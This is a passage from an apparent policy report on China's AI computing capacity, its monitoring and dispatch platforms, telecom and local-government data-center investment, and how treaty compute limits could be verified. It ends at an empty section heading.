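The Politburo has classed computing with water and electricity, which makes a strict cap even harder to explain. But a cap on chips would not stop work on the national network, and would make that work more valuable. An executive at Sugon, which runs a large computing center in Zhengzhou, says that sharing jobs between centers raised utilization across the company's network from below 50% to full capacity. If that is accurate, Sugon's network at least doubled its output without adding chips. Other centers may have less to gain, but sharing jobs would be one of the few ways left to increase output under a freeze.

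### Capacity and the 2030 target

China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to an MIIT official's announcement reported in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). The first two figures below are calculated from official growth rates.

| End of | AI capacity in EFLOPS |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 790 |
| September 2025 | about 1,050 |
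| December 2025 | 1,590 |
| March 2026 | 1,880 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 |
| December 2030 (MIIT target) | 9,800 |

To meet the target, capacity would have to grow by about 37% a year from September 2026, which is much slower than its current percentage growth. If China kept adding 407 EFLOPS every quarter, as it did from July to September, it would have about 9,500 EFLOPS at the end of 2030. MIIT may have been cautious because it doesn't know how many chips Chinese factories will be able to make.

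A freeze at the September 2026 level would leave China with about a quarter of the capacity MIIT wants by 2030. The difference, 7,200 EFLOPS, is equivalent to roughly seven million H100s. Private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance would have bought many of these chips, so only part of the forgone investment would be public. The date of a freeze would also matter a lot, since the official count rose by more than 500 EFLOPS in the last three months of 2025.

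These figures are the total computing power of the machines if all of them ran at full speed. They don't show how many chips are in use, how old the chips are, or whether they sit in one large cluster or many small ones. Two countries with the same number of EFLOPS could therefore differ greatly in their ability to train a large model.

The figures also depend on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Many AI chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and much slower with 32-bit numbers. CGTN gives the March figure in the 16-bit format. MIIT's plan does not specify a format for its 2030 target, but its starting point of 1,590 EFLOPS matches the National Data Administration's count for the end of 2025, reported in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The target is therefore almost certainly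 in 16-bit operations too. A treaty would have to specify the format, because a government could halve or double its apparent capacity by switching formats.

MIIT also plans the "orderly" deployment of bigger clusters, some with 10,000 chips and others with 100,000 or more. In Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, the energy company Envision is building a campus for up to a million chips and 1,000 EFLOPS. If the whole campus worked as one cluster, it would be ten times the limit in Aguirre's proposal and a hundred times the limit in Miotti's. Concentrating chips in a few huge sites would make them easier for inspectors to find, but it would also give China more clusters that exceed such limits.

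### What a data center reports

Two national platforms collect data on computing capacity. The National Data Administration is responsible for the monitoring and dispatch platform of the national computing network. MIIT guides the other, the China Computing Platform.

By the end of March 2026, the first platform had connected 1,370 EFLOPS, or about 72% of the country's AI capacity, CGTN reported. By late August it was monitoring 1,450 EFLOPS, according to *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). That is about 66% of China's June capacity, so data centers seem to be opening faster than the platform can connect them. It is still officially named a testing and verification platform.

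MIIT announced in September that its platform had achieved nationwide monitoring. *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (周, 2026) lists the problems the platform was meant to solve, including out-of-date monitoring and the lack of a reliable inventory. Until recently, then, the government did not have a very good idea of how much computing power the country had. The platform is now linked to those of all 31 provincial-level regions, but it may not cover every data center, because some may not report to their province.

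厦门市算力调度服务平台 (2025), a technical manual from the coastal city of Xiamen, shows what data a local platform can collect, though other cities may ask for less. Each computing center in Xiamen sends the city a daily report listing every AI chip card's identification number, brand and model, the server that holds it, and its rated speed. If the manufacturer lists a range of speeds, the center must enter the highest. The manual gives the unit as trillions of operations but doesn't specify the precision.

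The center also names its customers and gives their company registration codes and industries. It reports how much capacity each customer rented that day, with Chinese and Nvidia chips listed separately, and how busy each customer's chips, memory and network connections were each hour. It reports how much capacity it has sold in total and how much is left.

Xiamen's reports contain two measures of use. The overall "usage rate" is the share of capacity that customers have rented. A center that has rented out half its chips has a rate of 50%, even if the customers never turn them on. The hourly figures show whether the chips are working, so they are needed to determine how much computing China does rather than how much it sells.

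### How a job finds spare capacity

MIIT is also setting up regional nodes, which work as local marketplaces for computing power. It had approved 17 by mid-2026. The official blueprint, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, describes how they should work:

1. A data center registers with its regional node and receives a unique identifier, which the node files with the national node.
2. The center connects its systems to the node through a standard interface, so that the node can see what is available.
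3. A customer submits a request, and the node searches for a center with suitable chips and a good enough network connection.
4. A cloud provider, telecom company or other reseller passes the job to the center and makes sure that it runs.
5. The node collects data on the transaction and reports it to the national node.

A China Mobile product manager told People's Daily that dispatchers consider how urgent a job is, what type of chip it needs and how much the customer can pay. People still do some of the matching by hand. When a technology company urgently needed capacity for training, staff at a data center near Chengdu found it on a regional platform. The center has about 10 EFLOPS of its own and shared capacity available there.

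The most heavily used system is probably the National Supercomputing Internet, which links more than 30 centers in 17 provinces. It had over 250,000 chip cards by September 2026, 95% of them Chinese, and was handling more than 300,000 jobs a day, according to the NetEase article. These cards provide a small part of the national total computing power. They would provide 250 EFLOPS if every card were as fast as an H100, but most Chinese cards are slower.

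Connecting the machines is easier than making them interchangeable. A program written for Nvidia chips may need weeks of work before it runs well on Huawei's. Yuan Jinhui, who heads the AI cloud company SiliconFlow, compares China's computing supply to a housing market with many homes built to different standards, most of them bare shells that a customer can't move into right away.

### What officials can see and what they can order

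The computing network shows customers which data centers have free capacity and helps them reserve it, but the data centers decide which customers to accept. The blueprint for the regional nodes contains no procedure for ordering a data center to take a job or to stop one. "Dispatch" therefore means less here than it does in a power grid, where a controller can tell a plant to cut its output.

Companies build the parts of the national computing network that find capacity and handle sales, with local officials organizing them. MIIT's local communications administrations run the identifier system and the security monitoring themselves. They could probably enforce a limit by refusing an identifier to any center that broke it, but this would only keep the center out of the public marketplace. A company that used its own chips to train its own models wouldn't need an identifier.

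Private clusters are the most worrying gap. The action plan for linking data centers covers "public" computing resources, which appears to mean capacity that outside customers can rent. It aims to connect the leading companies' public capacity by 2026 and nearly all public capacity by 2028, but it sets no such goal for clusters that AI developers keep for themselves. The national monitoring platform may include some of these clusters, but it isn't clear whose machines make up the third of capacity that it had not connected by August. Their absence hardly matters for a treaty if they are mostly old servers in small offices, but if they belong to companies like ByteDance and DeepSeek, the platform is missing the clusters that inspectors would most want to see.

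The government could use the platforms to work out where to look, but to enforce a limit it would need separate powers, such as MIIT's licenses or control over the electricity supply, and it would depend on local officials to apply them.

### Which data a compute limit would need

The platforms exist to sell and balance capacity. MIIT's platform has a "computing supermarket" with more than 2,000 products, and Xiamen collects the number of new customers each center gains per month. Some of the data would still be useful for a compute limit. The table compares the data each kind of limit would require with the data Xiamen collects.

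| Limit | What inspectors would need to know | What Xiamen collects | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of clusters | Where every chip is | Each card's number, model and server | Proof that the list is complete |
| Freeze or equal ceiling | Total capacity in a common unit | Each card's rated speed | The precision, and any center that does not report |
| Cap on cluster size | Which chips can work together | The server and resource pool each card belongs to | The speed of the links between servers |
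| Training threshold | How much computation went into each model | Each customer's rented capacity and hourly use | What each job was for, and which jobs belong to the same model |

A freeze would be the easiest limit to monitor with this data, and a training threshold would be the hardest. But even for a threshold, inspectors could use the data to rule out most customers. The manual's fictional sample customer rents 100 PFLOPS (a tenth of an EFLOPS). If its chips were 85% busy around the clock, it would need at least about 33 hours to do 10²² FLOP, enough for a training run to need approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would need at least 136 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where that treaty bans training. Inspectors could ignore anyone who rented much less. Because the reports include registration codes, inspectors could also add up what one company rented from several centers,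 though a determined developer could rent through shell companies.

It would be harder to find out what the remaining large customers were doing. Xiamen also collects information on contracts, and the manual has a table of codes for the intended application, but these codes can't confirm what a customer actually did. Hourly use is another clue. In one of the manual's invented examples, a customer's chips are 48% busy at five in the morning and 95% busy at ten. That looks like a service whose users are asleep at night, whereas a large training run would normally keep its chips busy at all hours. But a developer who knew what inspectors were looking for could disguise a training run by slowing it down at night or mixing in other work.

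All of this relies on data centers reporting accurately. Xiamen's system encrypts and signs each report, which protects it from tampering in transit but doesn't stop a center from entering false numbers. A center that wants customers now has a good reason to report its spare capacity accurately, but the data would probably become less reliable just as foreign governments began to depend on it. If a freeze looked likely, owners and local governments might exaggerate their capacity to secure a higher baseline. Once a limit was in force, those above it would have a reason to hide chips.

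## State-owned telecom companies as owners of AI data centers

China's three big telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, built the country's phone networks and now buy AI chips by the tens of thousands. They also own fiber links between the computing hubs and run platforms that send work between data centers. They would lose money directly under a compute limit because they own the machines and rent them out, whereas a guidance fund would lose money only if the companies it backs did badly.

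### Who owns them and who runs them

Each company has a parent that belongs to the central government and answers to SASAC. A listed company below the parent runs the networks and data centers. China Mobile's parent held 68.67% of the listed company in June 2026 and public investors held the rest, according to China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* (2026). China Telecom's parent also holds a majority.

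China Unicom's parent owns 36.5% of a company listed in Shanghai, which holds part of the company listed in Hong Kong. The ownership chart in China Unicom's *Annual Report 2025* implies that the parent controls about 80% of the Hong Kong company's shares but has an economic interest of only about 52%. The remaining economic interest belongs to outside investors, including private technology companies that invested during a 2017 reform. The parent could therefore order China Unicom to shut down a data center and bear only about half of the loss.

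The Communist Party chooses the top executives of the parent companies, and the same people usually run the listed subsidiaries. China Telecom's newest executive vice president, Li Yunzhuang, is also deputy general manager of its state-owned parent, according to *中国电信2026年半年报* (张, 2026). Executives also move between companies, much as provincial officials move between posts. Chen Zhongyue, who chairs China Mobile, used to chair its competitor China Unicom.

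SASAC grades central state-owned companies mainly on profit, debt, return on equity, research spending, productivity and cash flow. It also grades their technical work, and gave top marks to a cloud research group that China Telecom leads. China Mobile's chairman and chief executive own no shares or options in the listed company, so they would not directly lose money if its share price fell, but a bad grade for the company could keep them from getting their next job.

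The companies pay large dividends. China Mobile's interim dividend for 2026 is about 54 billion yuan, of which its parent will receive about 37 billion ($5.6 billion). China Telecom is paying out 75% of its first-half profit, or 14.7 billion yuan, and China Unicom paid out 61.3% of its profit for 2025 (China Unicom, 2026). The parents pass part of their profits to the finance ministry. A limit that reduced the companies' profits would therefore also reduce the state's income from them, though most of this income still comes from phone and internet services.

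### From phone calls to tokens

China Mobile's revenue from traditional telecom services has stopped growing. In the first half of 2026, its customers used 16% more mobile data than a year earlier, but its revenue from mobile data fell by 10.8%, partly because of a tax change. Voice revenue fell by 9.5%, while computing revenue grew by 14%.

According to Caixin Global's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026), China Telecom's revenue growth slowed from 6.7% in 2023 to 3.1% in 2024. It fell to 0.1% in 2025. Ordinary cloud services no longer offset this slowdown. Cloud revenue grew by 67.9% in 2023 but by only 7.8% in the first half of 2026. Revenue from AI computing, which is still small, grew by 95%.

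All three companies now sell tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, much as they used to sell minutes and gigabytes. Selling tokens requires chips for inference, so a cap on training might even help this business if it led developers to give up chips that the telecom companies could then use to serve customers.

### What they spend

The state-owned telecom companies have cut spending on phone networks to pay for data centers. Some of the computing figures in the table are calculated from published percentages.

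| Billion yuan | China Mobile | China Telecom | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending, 2025 | about 151 | 80.4 | 54.2 |
| Computing, 2025 | about 23 | about 20 | not disclosed |
| Total capital spending, first half of 2026 | 61.0 | 32.4 | 24.1 |
| Computing, first half of 2026 | 15.6 | nearly 16 | about 9 |
| Growth in computing from a year earlier | 71% | 97% | more than 80% |

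The 2025 figures come from company results and *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power Amid AI Boom* (Ning). For 2026, China Mobile's computing figure and China Telecom's growth rate come from a Shanghai Securities News article, *10万亿级大棋局* (网易, 2026). China Telecom's computing share, nearly half of its spending, comes from broker research summarized on the financial site CFi (中财网, 2026), and China Unicom's comes from its interim results (2026).

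The companies don't all define "computing" the same way. China Mobile's computing revenue covers data centers, cloud services and cloud applications, including online storage for ordinary phone users. Its budget lists "smart networks" separately, at 8.9 billion yuan in 2026. China Telecom reports its investment under the heading of a computing network. Its cloud revenue is about twice that of its whole "intelligence" division, so at least half of the cloud revenue must come from its communications division.

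China Unicom's computing revenue also includes "digital smart applications" and "cloud-AI services." The company seems to have widened this definition. It reported that computing made up just over 15% of revenue in 2025 and 23.6% in the first half of 2026, yet it described the second figure as a rise of 2.7 percentage points from a year earlier.

The investment totals are even harder to compare because they don't separate chips from buildings, power equipment and fiber. They can also leave out rented chips, which a company can count toward its capacity without buying them.

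On November 6, 2026, China Mobile announced plans to invest more than 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in computing in 2027, over two and a half times the 37.8 billion yuan it had budgeted for 2026. Chen Zhongyue expects the company's AI capacity to double in each of the next two years.

China Mobile can afford AI data centers without a local government to guarantee its debts or a venture fund to keep it in business. In June 2026, it had about 223 billion yuan in cash and bank deposits and only 9 billion yuan in long-term borrowing from banks and other lenders.

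### How much of China's AI capacity they own

| | China Mobile | China Telecom | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cloud or computing revenue, first half of 2026 | 52.9 billion yuan | 61.8 billion yuan | 41.9 billion yuan |
| AI capacity in 2025 results | 92.5 EFLOPS, some of it rented | 46 EFLOPS | 45 EFLOPS |
| AI capacity, June 2026 | 112.7 EFLOPS, some of it rented | 70.8 EFLOPS | no update |
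| Largest clusters reported | several with over 10,000 chips | four with 10,000 chips | 10,000-chip centers |

The three companies probably own around a tenth of China's AI capacity, but there is no reliable figure. The capacity they reported in their 2025 results adds up to about 184 EFLOPS, or 11.5% of the national total at the end of that year. The sum for June 2026 is about 229 EFLOPS, or 10.5%, but this assumes that China Unicom added nothing in six months, which is unlikely. China Mobile's figure includes rented chips, and only China Mobile specifies that it uses the 16-bit format.

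State-owned telecom companies own a smaller share of China's AI chips than one might expect from their prominence in state plans. Other owners, such as private technology companies and local governments, have most of the chips.

The telecom companies have a much larger share of the buildings, however. They rent space and electricity to customers who bring their own chips. China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so 7 gigawatts could power more than four million of them. China Mobile's own AI capacity is equivalent to about 113,000 H100s. Much of the 7 gigawatts may not have been built yet, but inspectors who visited the company's sites would find many chips that belong to its customers.

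The biggest clusters are about the size at which the looser treaty proposals start to apply. Miotti's plan would prohibit clusters above about 10,000 H100s. Most Chinese chips are slower than an H100, so a cluster of 10,000 of them would probably be just under the cap. China Mobile is planning several "ultra-large" clusters. A cap on cluster size would force it to redesign those projects, but most existing sites could stay as they are.

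### Their part in the national plan

Reuters reported that the draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centers would have state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom operate most of the sites and connect them. If Beijing adopts the plan, these companies' share of national capacity should rise well above a tenth.

The state-owned telecom companies already run dispatch platforms for computing power. China Telecom's platform, Xirang, works with more than 20 types of chip and had access to 118.8 EFLOPS by June 2026. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) puts the company's own capacity at 70.8 EFLOPS, so about 48 EFLOPS belonged to others. China Mobile's platform is called "Computing Network Brain", and China Unicom's is called Xingluo. The government could tell the companies to turn away a developer that had exceeded a training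 limit, which would be simpler than persuading hundreds of separate data centers to do so.

State-owned telecom companies are also among the biggest customers for Chinese chips, which the rules on state-funded data centers favor. In October 2026 China Mobile sought bids for 20,480 chip cards, along with switches and storage. Five suppliers each bid about 11.6 billion yuan, according to the China Securities Journal article on 网易, and all five offered Chinese chips. That is about 570,000 yuan per card, including the other equipment. Unofficial sellers were then asking an inflated price for Nvidia H200 servers, and China Mobile's price per card is about three-quarters of theirs per chip, so it is paying a high price for Chinese technology.

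In November, China Telecom invited bids for 5,248 AI servers and related equipment at a maximum price of 25.8 billion yuan. The purchase could cost more than the company spent on computing in all of 2025. If each server holds eight chips, as is common, the purchase would add about 42,000 chips.

China Telecom has also bought shares in two Chinese chipmakers, Moore Threads and MetaX, and China Mobile plans to invest more in chip companies. A freeze would therefore hurt the telecom companies as shareholders, even though it would save them money as customers.

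### What a limit would cost them

A freeze would cancel most of China Mobile's plan for 2027. The company would lose the expected income from the new data centers but keep the 100 billion yuan. If it paid all of that out as a dividend, its parent would receive almost 69 billion. Contracts already signed would reduce the savings, but in June 2026 China Mobile's outstanding commitments for all equipment and buildings, including phone networks, were only 29 billion.

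A freeze on adding chips would hurt the companies' plans for growth, but it might make their existing chips more profitable. China Mobile reports that more than 90% of its AI capacity in service is in use, and China Telecom reports 94%. Customers may leave some of the chips they rent idle, but the companies have little capacity left to sell. If demand kept growing and nobody could add chips, the companies could raise their prices, unless the government stopped them.

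Switching off existing chips would be worse. Accounting rules require a company to write down an asset that can no longer earn back its value in the accounts, which reduces profit. If China Mobile had to write off everything it invested in computing from the start of 2025 to June 2026, it would lose about 39 billion yuan, or less than 3% of shareholders' equity. On the same assumption, China Telecom would lose about 36 billion yuan, which is nearly 8% of its equity and slightly more than its 2025 profit.

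These cases are deliberately harsh. Buildings and fiber would keep some value, and no published proposal would require the companies to give up every AI chip. AI computing has also brought in little money so far. China Mobile earned 5.3 billion yuan from it in the first half of 2026, about 1% of its operating revenue.

The potential loss is growing fast, though. If China Mobile carries out its plans, it will have invested about 160 billion yuan in computing from 2025 through 2027, which is 11% of its present equity and more than a year's profit. It could survive losing all of that, but a limit that took effect in 2028 would put about four times as much of its money at risk as one that took effect in mid-2026.

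### Who would absorb the loss

If China Mobile wrote off 39 billion yuan, its state-owned parent would bear about 27 billion and public investors about 12 billion, before any tax relief. The state would receive smaller dividends and less tax. A write-off at Tencent would fall mostly on private shareholders, the largest of which is the Dutch investment company Prosus. Beijing would still lose some tax, but it would have no shareholding of its own at risk. If only money mattered, Beijing would probably find it easier to impose a loss on Tencent than on China Mobile.

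The state could more easily order China Mobile to shut down a data center. It can act through the parent company, which has enough votes to win at a shareholders' meeting, or replace the chairman. Minority shareholders could complain or sell their shares, and independent directors could object, but neither group could keep a data center running against the Party's wishes.

With a private company, the state would have to use its regulatory powers, such as withdrawing a license or cutting off electricity. The founder may have a fortune at stake and good reason to ask for exemptions, delay, or move work abroad. But private companies in China rarely defy a direct order. ByteDance and Tencent, for example, left their Nvidia chips in Hong Kong when officials told them to. The difference between state and private ownership is therefore smaller in China than in a country where companies can sue the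 government and expect to win.

China's government has already reduced the telecom companies' profits substantially. On January 1, 2026, it raised the value-added tax on mobile data, text messages and broadband from 6% to 9%. China Mobile's first-half profit fell by 5.3 billion yuan and China Telecom's by 3.4 billion. Both companies reported that profit would have grown without the change, so it must have cost them at least 8.7 billion yuan together. China Unicom's profit fell by 34.6%, and the company attributed this to the tax and to the timing of employee benefits. The treasury received the money from the tax increase, but nobody would receive the money a company lost by switching off its chips.

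### Do they lobby or obey?

Some evidence suggests that the companies mainly carry out orders. They had to accept the tax increase, and in the late 2010s the government repeatedly told them to cut mobile data prices. In 2015 they transferred their phone towers to a shared company, China Tower, because the government wanted them to stop building duplicates. They received cash and shares in return, but the transfer shows that the government can reorganize their infrastructure when it considers the result more efficient. China Unicom describes itself as part of the industry's "national team" and lists political duties ahead of economic ones.

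All three companies also increased their computing investment sharply in the first half of 2026. This is weaker evidence of obedience to the state than it appears, because they had announced higher budgets in March, before the Politburo included computing in its "six networks" in April, and all three had the same commercial reason to spend more. However, China Mobile's much larger plan for 2027 came after the Politburo's decision, and political encouragement probably influenced its size.

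The companies also have strong reasons to lobby for expansion. Their phone business is stagnant, their AI chips are nearly all in use, and their executives need growth to report to SASAC. They have good access to the officials who write the plans. Liu Liehong, the first head of the National Data Administration, had been chairman of China Unicom. In September 2026 China Mobile's general manager, Chen Yangfan, set out the company's plans for computing and chip investment at a conference where MIIT officials also spoke. These facts do not prove that the companies changed a policy, and lobbying inside the Chinese state seldom leaves a public record.

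The two views are compatible if the companies have influence before a decision but very little after it. They know how full their data centers are and what new ones cost, so officials who want to estimate the effects of a limit would have to ask them. An executive who had just promised to double the company's capacity would be tempted to exaggerate the damage a limit would do. But once the Politburo had agreed to a limit, openly refusing to carry it out would end that executive's career.

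## Local-government subsidies for data centers

Local governments have subsidized data centers of every quality, and they own many of the emptiest ones. A county that borrowed to build a data center may struggle to repay the loan even without limits on computing power, whereas China Mobile could still pay its debts if it lost every AI chip it owns.

### Land, power, equity, loans and purchases

Urban land in China belongs to the state, and cities sell companies the right to use it for a fixed period. They usually charge much less for industrial land than for housing land, in the hope that a factory or data center will bring in tax later. In Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui, a $37 billion data center project is taking over farmland, according to TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country*. A city that sells land cheaply gives up income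 but records no spending, so this subsidy is hard to measure. If a treaty left a data center empty, the amount the city had received for the land wouldn't change, but the city could lose the tax it had hoped for.

Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly pay up to half the electricity bills of large data centers that use Chinese chips, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. At Inner Mongolia's green electricity price of 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a data center that drew 100 megawatts all year would owe about 307 million yuan, of which the province would pay up to 153 million yuan ($23 million). The subsidy depends on electricity use, so a limit that switched off chips would reduce the province's spending.

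A city can also own the data center. In July 2026 a city-owned company in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, was working on a computing network designed for 100,000 chips, according to the commentary *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026). Other cities buy shares in companies through guidance funds, often on condition that the companies bring business to the city.

Chinese law restricts direct borrowing by local governments, so most cities have financing companies that borrow on their behalf. 赛格大道 argues that these companies bear most of the cost of local computing centers and were already deep in debt. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, at one point planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan. If its financing company had borrowed 70% of that at 3% interest, it would have owed about 32 million yuan a year in interest alone, whether or not the chips were working.

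Governments are also customers. In a story carried by Malay Mail (2025), Reuters reviewed procurement documents for data centers and found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in 2024, ten times as much as in 2023. Another 12.4 billion yuan followed in roughly the first half of 2025, most of it in the far-western region of Xinjiang. Reuters did not separate hardware purchases from rented capacity. A project manager at a server company said investors and local governments often build without checking demand because they expect government bodies and state-owned companies to be the buyers.

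### How a compute voucher works

A compute voucher pays part of a customer's bill for rented computing power. Shenzhen, the technology center next to Hong Kong, offers one of the most generous. Companies, universities and research institutes there can apply if they spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on AI computing, according to the city's science and technology bureau, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025). The voucher covers up to half the contract, or 60% for a company less than a year old, with a limit of 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) per customer each year.

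If a robotics company rents 12 million yuan's worth of computing to train a model, it pays the data center 6 million yuan in cash and 6 million with a voucher. After finishing the job, the data center sends the city the contract, invoices, bank records and evidence of the training results. The bureau's 2026 redemption guide allows 60 working days for the review, after which the city pays the data center the 6 million covered by the voucher. On a 30-million-yuan contract, half the bill would be 15 million, but vouchers are capped at 10 million, so the company would pay the other 20 million itself.

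Several rules guard against fraud and double payment. The customer and the data center can't have ownership ties. If a project gets other public money for computing, total subsidies can't exceed half of its contract, according to the bureau's checklist for 2026. A separate guide from 深圳市科技创新局 (2025) requires the data center to have an MIIT license, a system that logs use, and at least 300 PFLOPS of 16-bit capacity (about 300 H100s).

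Shenzhen's vouchers pay for training and for the inference that tests a model during training, but not for running a finished service. They therefore subsidize the activity that a training threshold would restrict. Shenzhen will pay half the price of contracts worth up to 20 million yuan. If a chip as fast as an H100 rents for less than about 36 yuan ($5) an hour and runs at half its peak speed, a 20-million-yuan contract buys more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training. But the city's files would be useful to inspectors because they contain evidence of what each subsidized customer trained, which Xiamen's monitoring platform doesn't collect.

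Other places pay less, and some now subsidize the use of finished models.

| Place | Share of the bill | Cap per customer | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 50%, or 60% for new companies | 10 million yuan a year | Training and related tests |
| Beijing E-Town | 30% | 20 million yuan a year | AI chips for training and applications |
| Liaoning | 30% | 2 million yuan a year | Rented computing |
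| Jiangxi | 20% for rented computing, 10% for tokens and datasets | 1.5 million yuan a year, with at most 1 million for rented computing | Rented computing, tokens and datasets |

E-Town, a development zone in southeastern Beijing, reimburses the customer instead of the data center. Under its 2026 guide, the zone sets aside 100 million yuan a year, which five companies could use up if each received the maximum. Liaoning lets cities add their own subsidies, but the total cannot exceed the same 30%, Yicai reported in October. Jiangxi handles applications through its provincial dispatch platform, according to 邵's *最高150万元！江西第二批算力券开始兑现* (2026). In November, Chongqing announced subsidies of up to 10 million yuan for buying computing power, 华龙网's *买算力最高补贴1000万元 重庆出台20条措施支持词元驱动数据产业* (2026) reports.

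Hubei said in September 2026 that it would raise its voucher rates and extend the vouchers to tokens as part of a package to support economic growth, according to Yicai. By then, many data centers with good chips were already full. When data centers can't add chips, a bigger voucher mostly lets them charge more. A freeze would have the same effect on vouchers everywhere, so cities would be paying data center owners for capacity the owners would have sold anyway. Vouchers are easy to end, though, since a city can stop issuing them.

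### Why officials want data centers

According to 赛格大道, superiors judge local officials by investment, the number of server racks, computing capacity and progress against the plan. Companies that rent chips care about price and reliability, so a city can do well on every official measure with a data center that hardly anyone uses. Beijing's actual goal is to have enough computing power without depending on foreign technology, but a mayor can report a data center's budget, rack count and opening ceremony more easily than progress toward that goal.

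The timing also favors officials over their cities. Data centers usually take two to three years to build, and a cluster of 10,000 chips needs another six to eight years to recover its cost, according to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭 2026), a commentary by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Officials seldom stay in one post that long, so the one who opens the data center will probably have left before anyone knows whether it will recover its cost, and a successor will have to deal with the loan.

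Cities needed something new to build because the property market had slumped, as Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* points out. Local governments' income from land sales fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024, according to the Ministry of Finance. Data centers can't replace that income, since they need little land and cities tend to sell it cheaply. But they add to a city's investment figures, as apartment towers used to.

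Chinese cities are also promoting industries other than AI. Yicai's city research institute, cited by 赛格大道, found AI in the new five-year plans of 119 cities, out of 293 at that administrative level, while 257 listed the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft. If a freeze stopped mayors from building data centers, most would have other fashionable projects to turn to, which should weaken local opposition. A few cities, however, have bet much more on computing.

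### Hohhot and Zhongwei

Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, approved more than 30 data center projects in about two years, with a combined capacity of roughly 1,140 EFLOPS, Shanghai Securities News reported in November 2026. That is equal to 44% of the country's AI capacity in September. Only a little over 150 EFLOPS was operating in the city by then, so most of the approved capacity had not yet come online. Hohhot has attracted 64 data center projects in all, from companies including Huawei, ByteDance's video app Douyin and the three telecom companies. Zhang Xuejun, the Party secretary of the city's investment promotion bureau, says computing has been one of the larger contributors to local investment.

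Data center development in Zhongwei, a desert city of just over a million people in Ningxia, began in 2013 when the city signed an agreement with Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district. Amazon compared 83 Chinese cities on 282 criteria before choosing Zhongwei for a data center. By September 2026, the city had 504,000 standard racks and 290 EFLOPS of computing capacity, equal to about 11% of the national AI total. In 2026 it signed agreements for four hardware factories and seven more data center projects, whose investors include ByteDance and the data center company VNET. The estimated investment is more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), or roughly 190,000 yuan per resident.

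Companies from elsewhere are paying for many of these sites, so a freeze would cause the two cities to lose more planned growth than equity. Hohhot could lose nearly 1,000 EFLOPS of approved capacity, equivalent to about a million H100s. Some of this capacity might never open even without a freeze, because companies often announce more than they build.

### Jobs and tax after construction

Once finished, even a very large data center rarely employs more than a few hundred people, including technicians, electricians and guards. In July 2026, Xinhua reported a forecast that the national computing network would create on the order of a million jobs. The forecast includes occupations such as AI trainer, and many of those jobs will be far from the desert.

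Official estimates of the effect on growth deserve even less trust. CAICT calculated in 2025 that each 1% increase in computing capacity raises GDP by 0.426%, according to Shanghai Securities News. If that were right, the 146% growth in AI capacity in the year to September 2026 would have increased China's GDP by about half.

Companies seldom publish how much tax each data center pays, but it is probably low in the early years. A site pays no profit tax until it makes a profit, and it can deduct the value-added tax on its equipment from the tax on its sales. The rate is 13% on chips and typically 6% on computing services, so the tax paid on 1 billion yuan of chips would offset the tax on the first 2.2 billion yuan of sales. The central government takes half of the value-added tax and 60% of the profit tax.

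Electricity sales may be worth more to a windy or sunny region. The 100-megawatt site in the earlier example would buy 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, some of it from wind and solar farms that have trouble finding other customers. Cities also use data centers to attract factories, which employ more people. Zhongwei's four hardware projects are an example, and Hohhot is expanding into equipment manufacturing. But a freeze on capacity would also hurt any factories that make servers.

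### The surplus of 2023 to 2025

According to The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024), by October 2024 China already had more data centers than demand required, and some had unsuitable chips. Three figures about the surplus have since spread widely, and Wang repeats all of them, but their origins are less well known.

Developers proposed more than 500 data center projects, according to the research firm KZ Consulting. Tom's Hardware dates all the proposals to 2023, while EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* spreads them over 2023 and 2024. EMARKETER also cites MIT Technology Review as reporting that over 150 of the sites were operating, so most of the 500 were still plans at that point, not idle buildings. A separate count by the National Data Administration in June 2026 found more than 500 AI computing centers in operation. Nearly 400 more were planned or under construction.

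The claim that data centers ran at 20% to 30% of capacity comes from the July 2025 Reuters story in Malay Mail. Four unnamed sources gave Reuters estimates in that range, and the story did not define utilization.

Reuters also found more than 100 canceled projects in the 18 months before July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. These cancellations show that local governments had begun to doubt they would get their money back. The amount lost can't be inferred from the number of cancellations, since a city that cancels before construction may lose very little.

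The NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centers in early 2025. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 that year and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. One of Reuters' sources said the NDRC wanted new projects to have a signed purchase agreement for their computing power and meet a minimum utilization rate. In 2026 it tightened the rules for new large sites as well and encouraged owners to consolidate inefficient ones, according to a July commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅).

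### What the utilization figures measure

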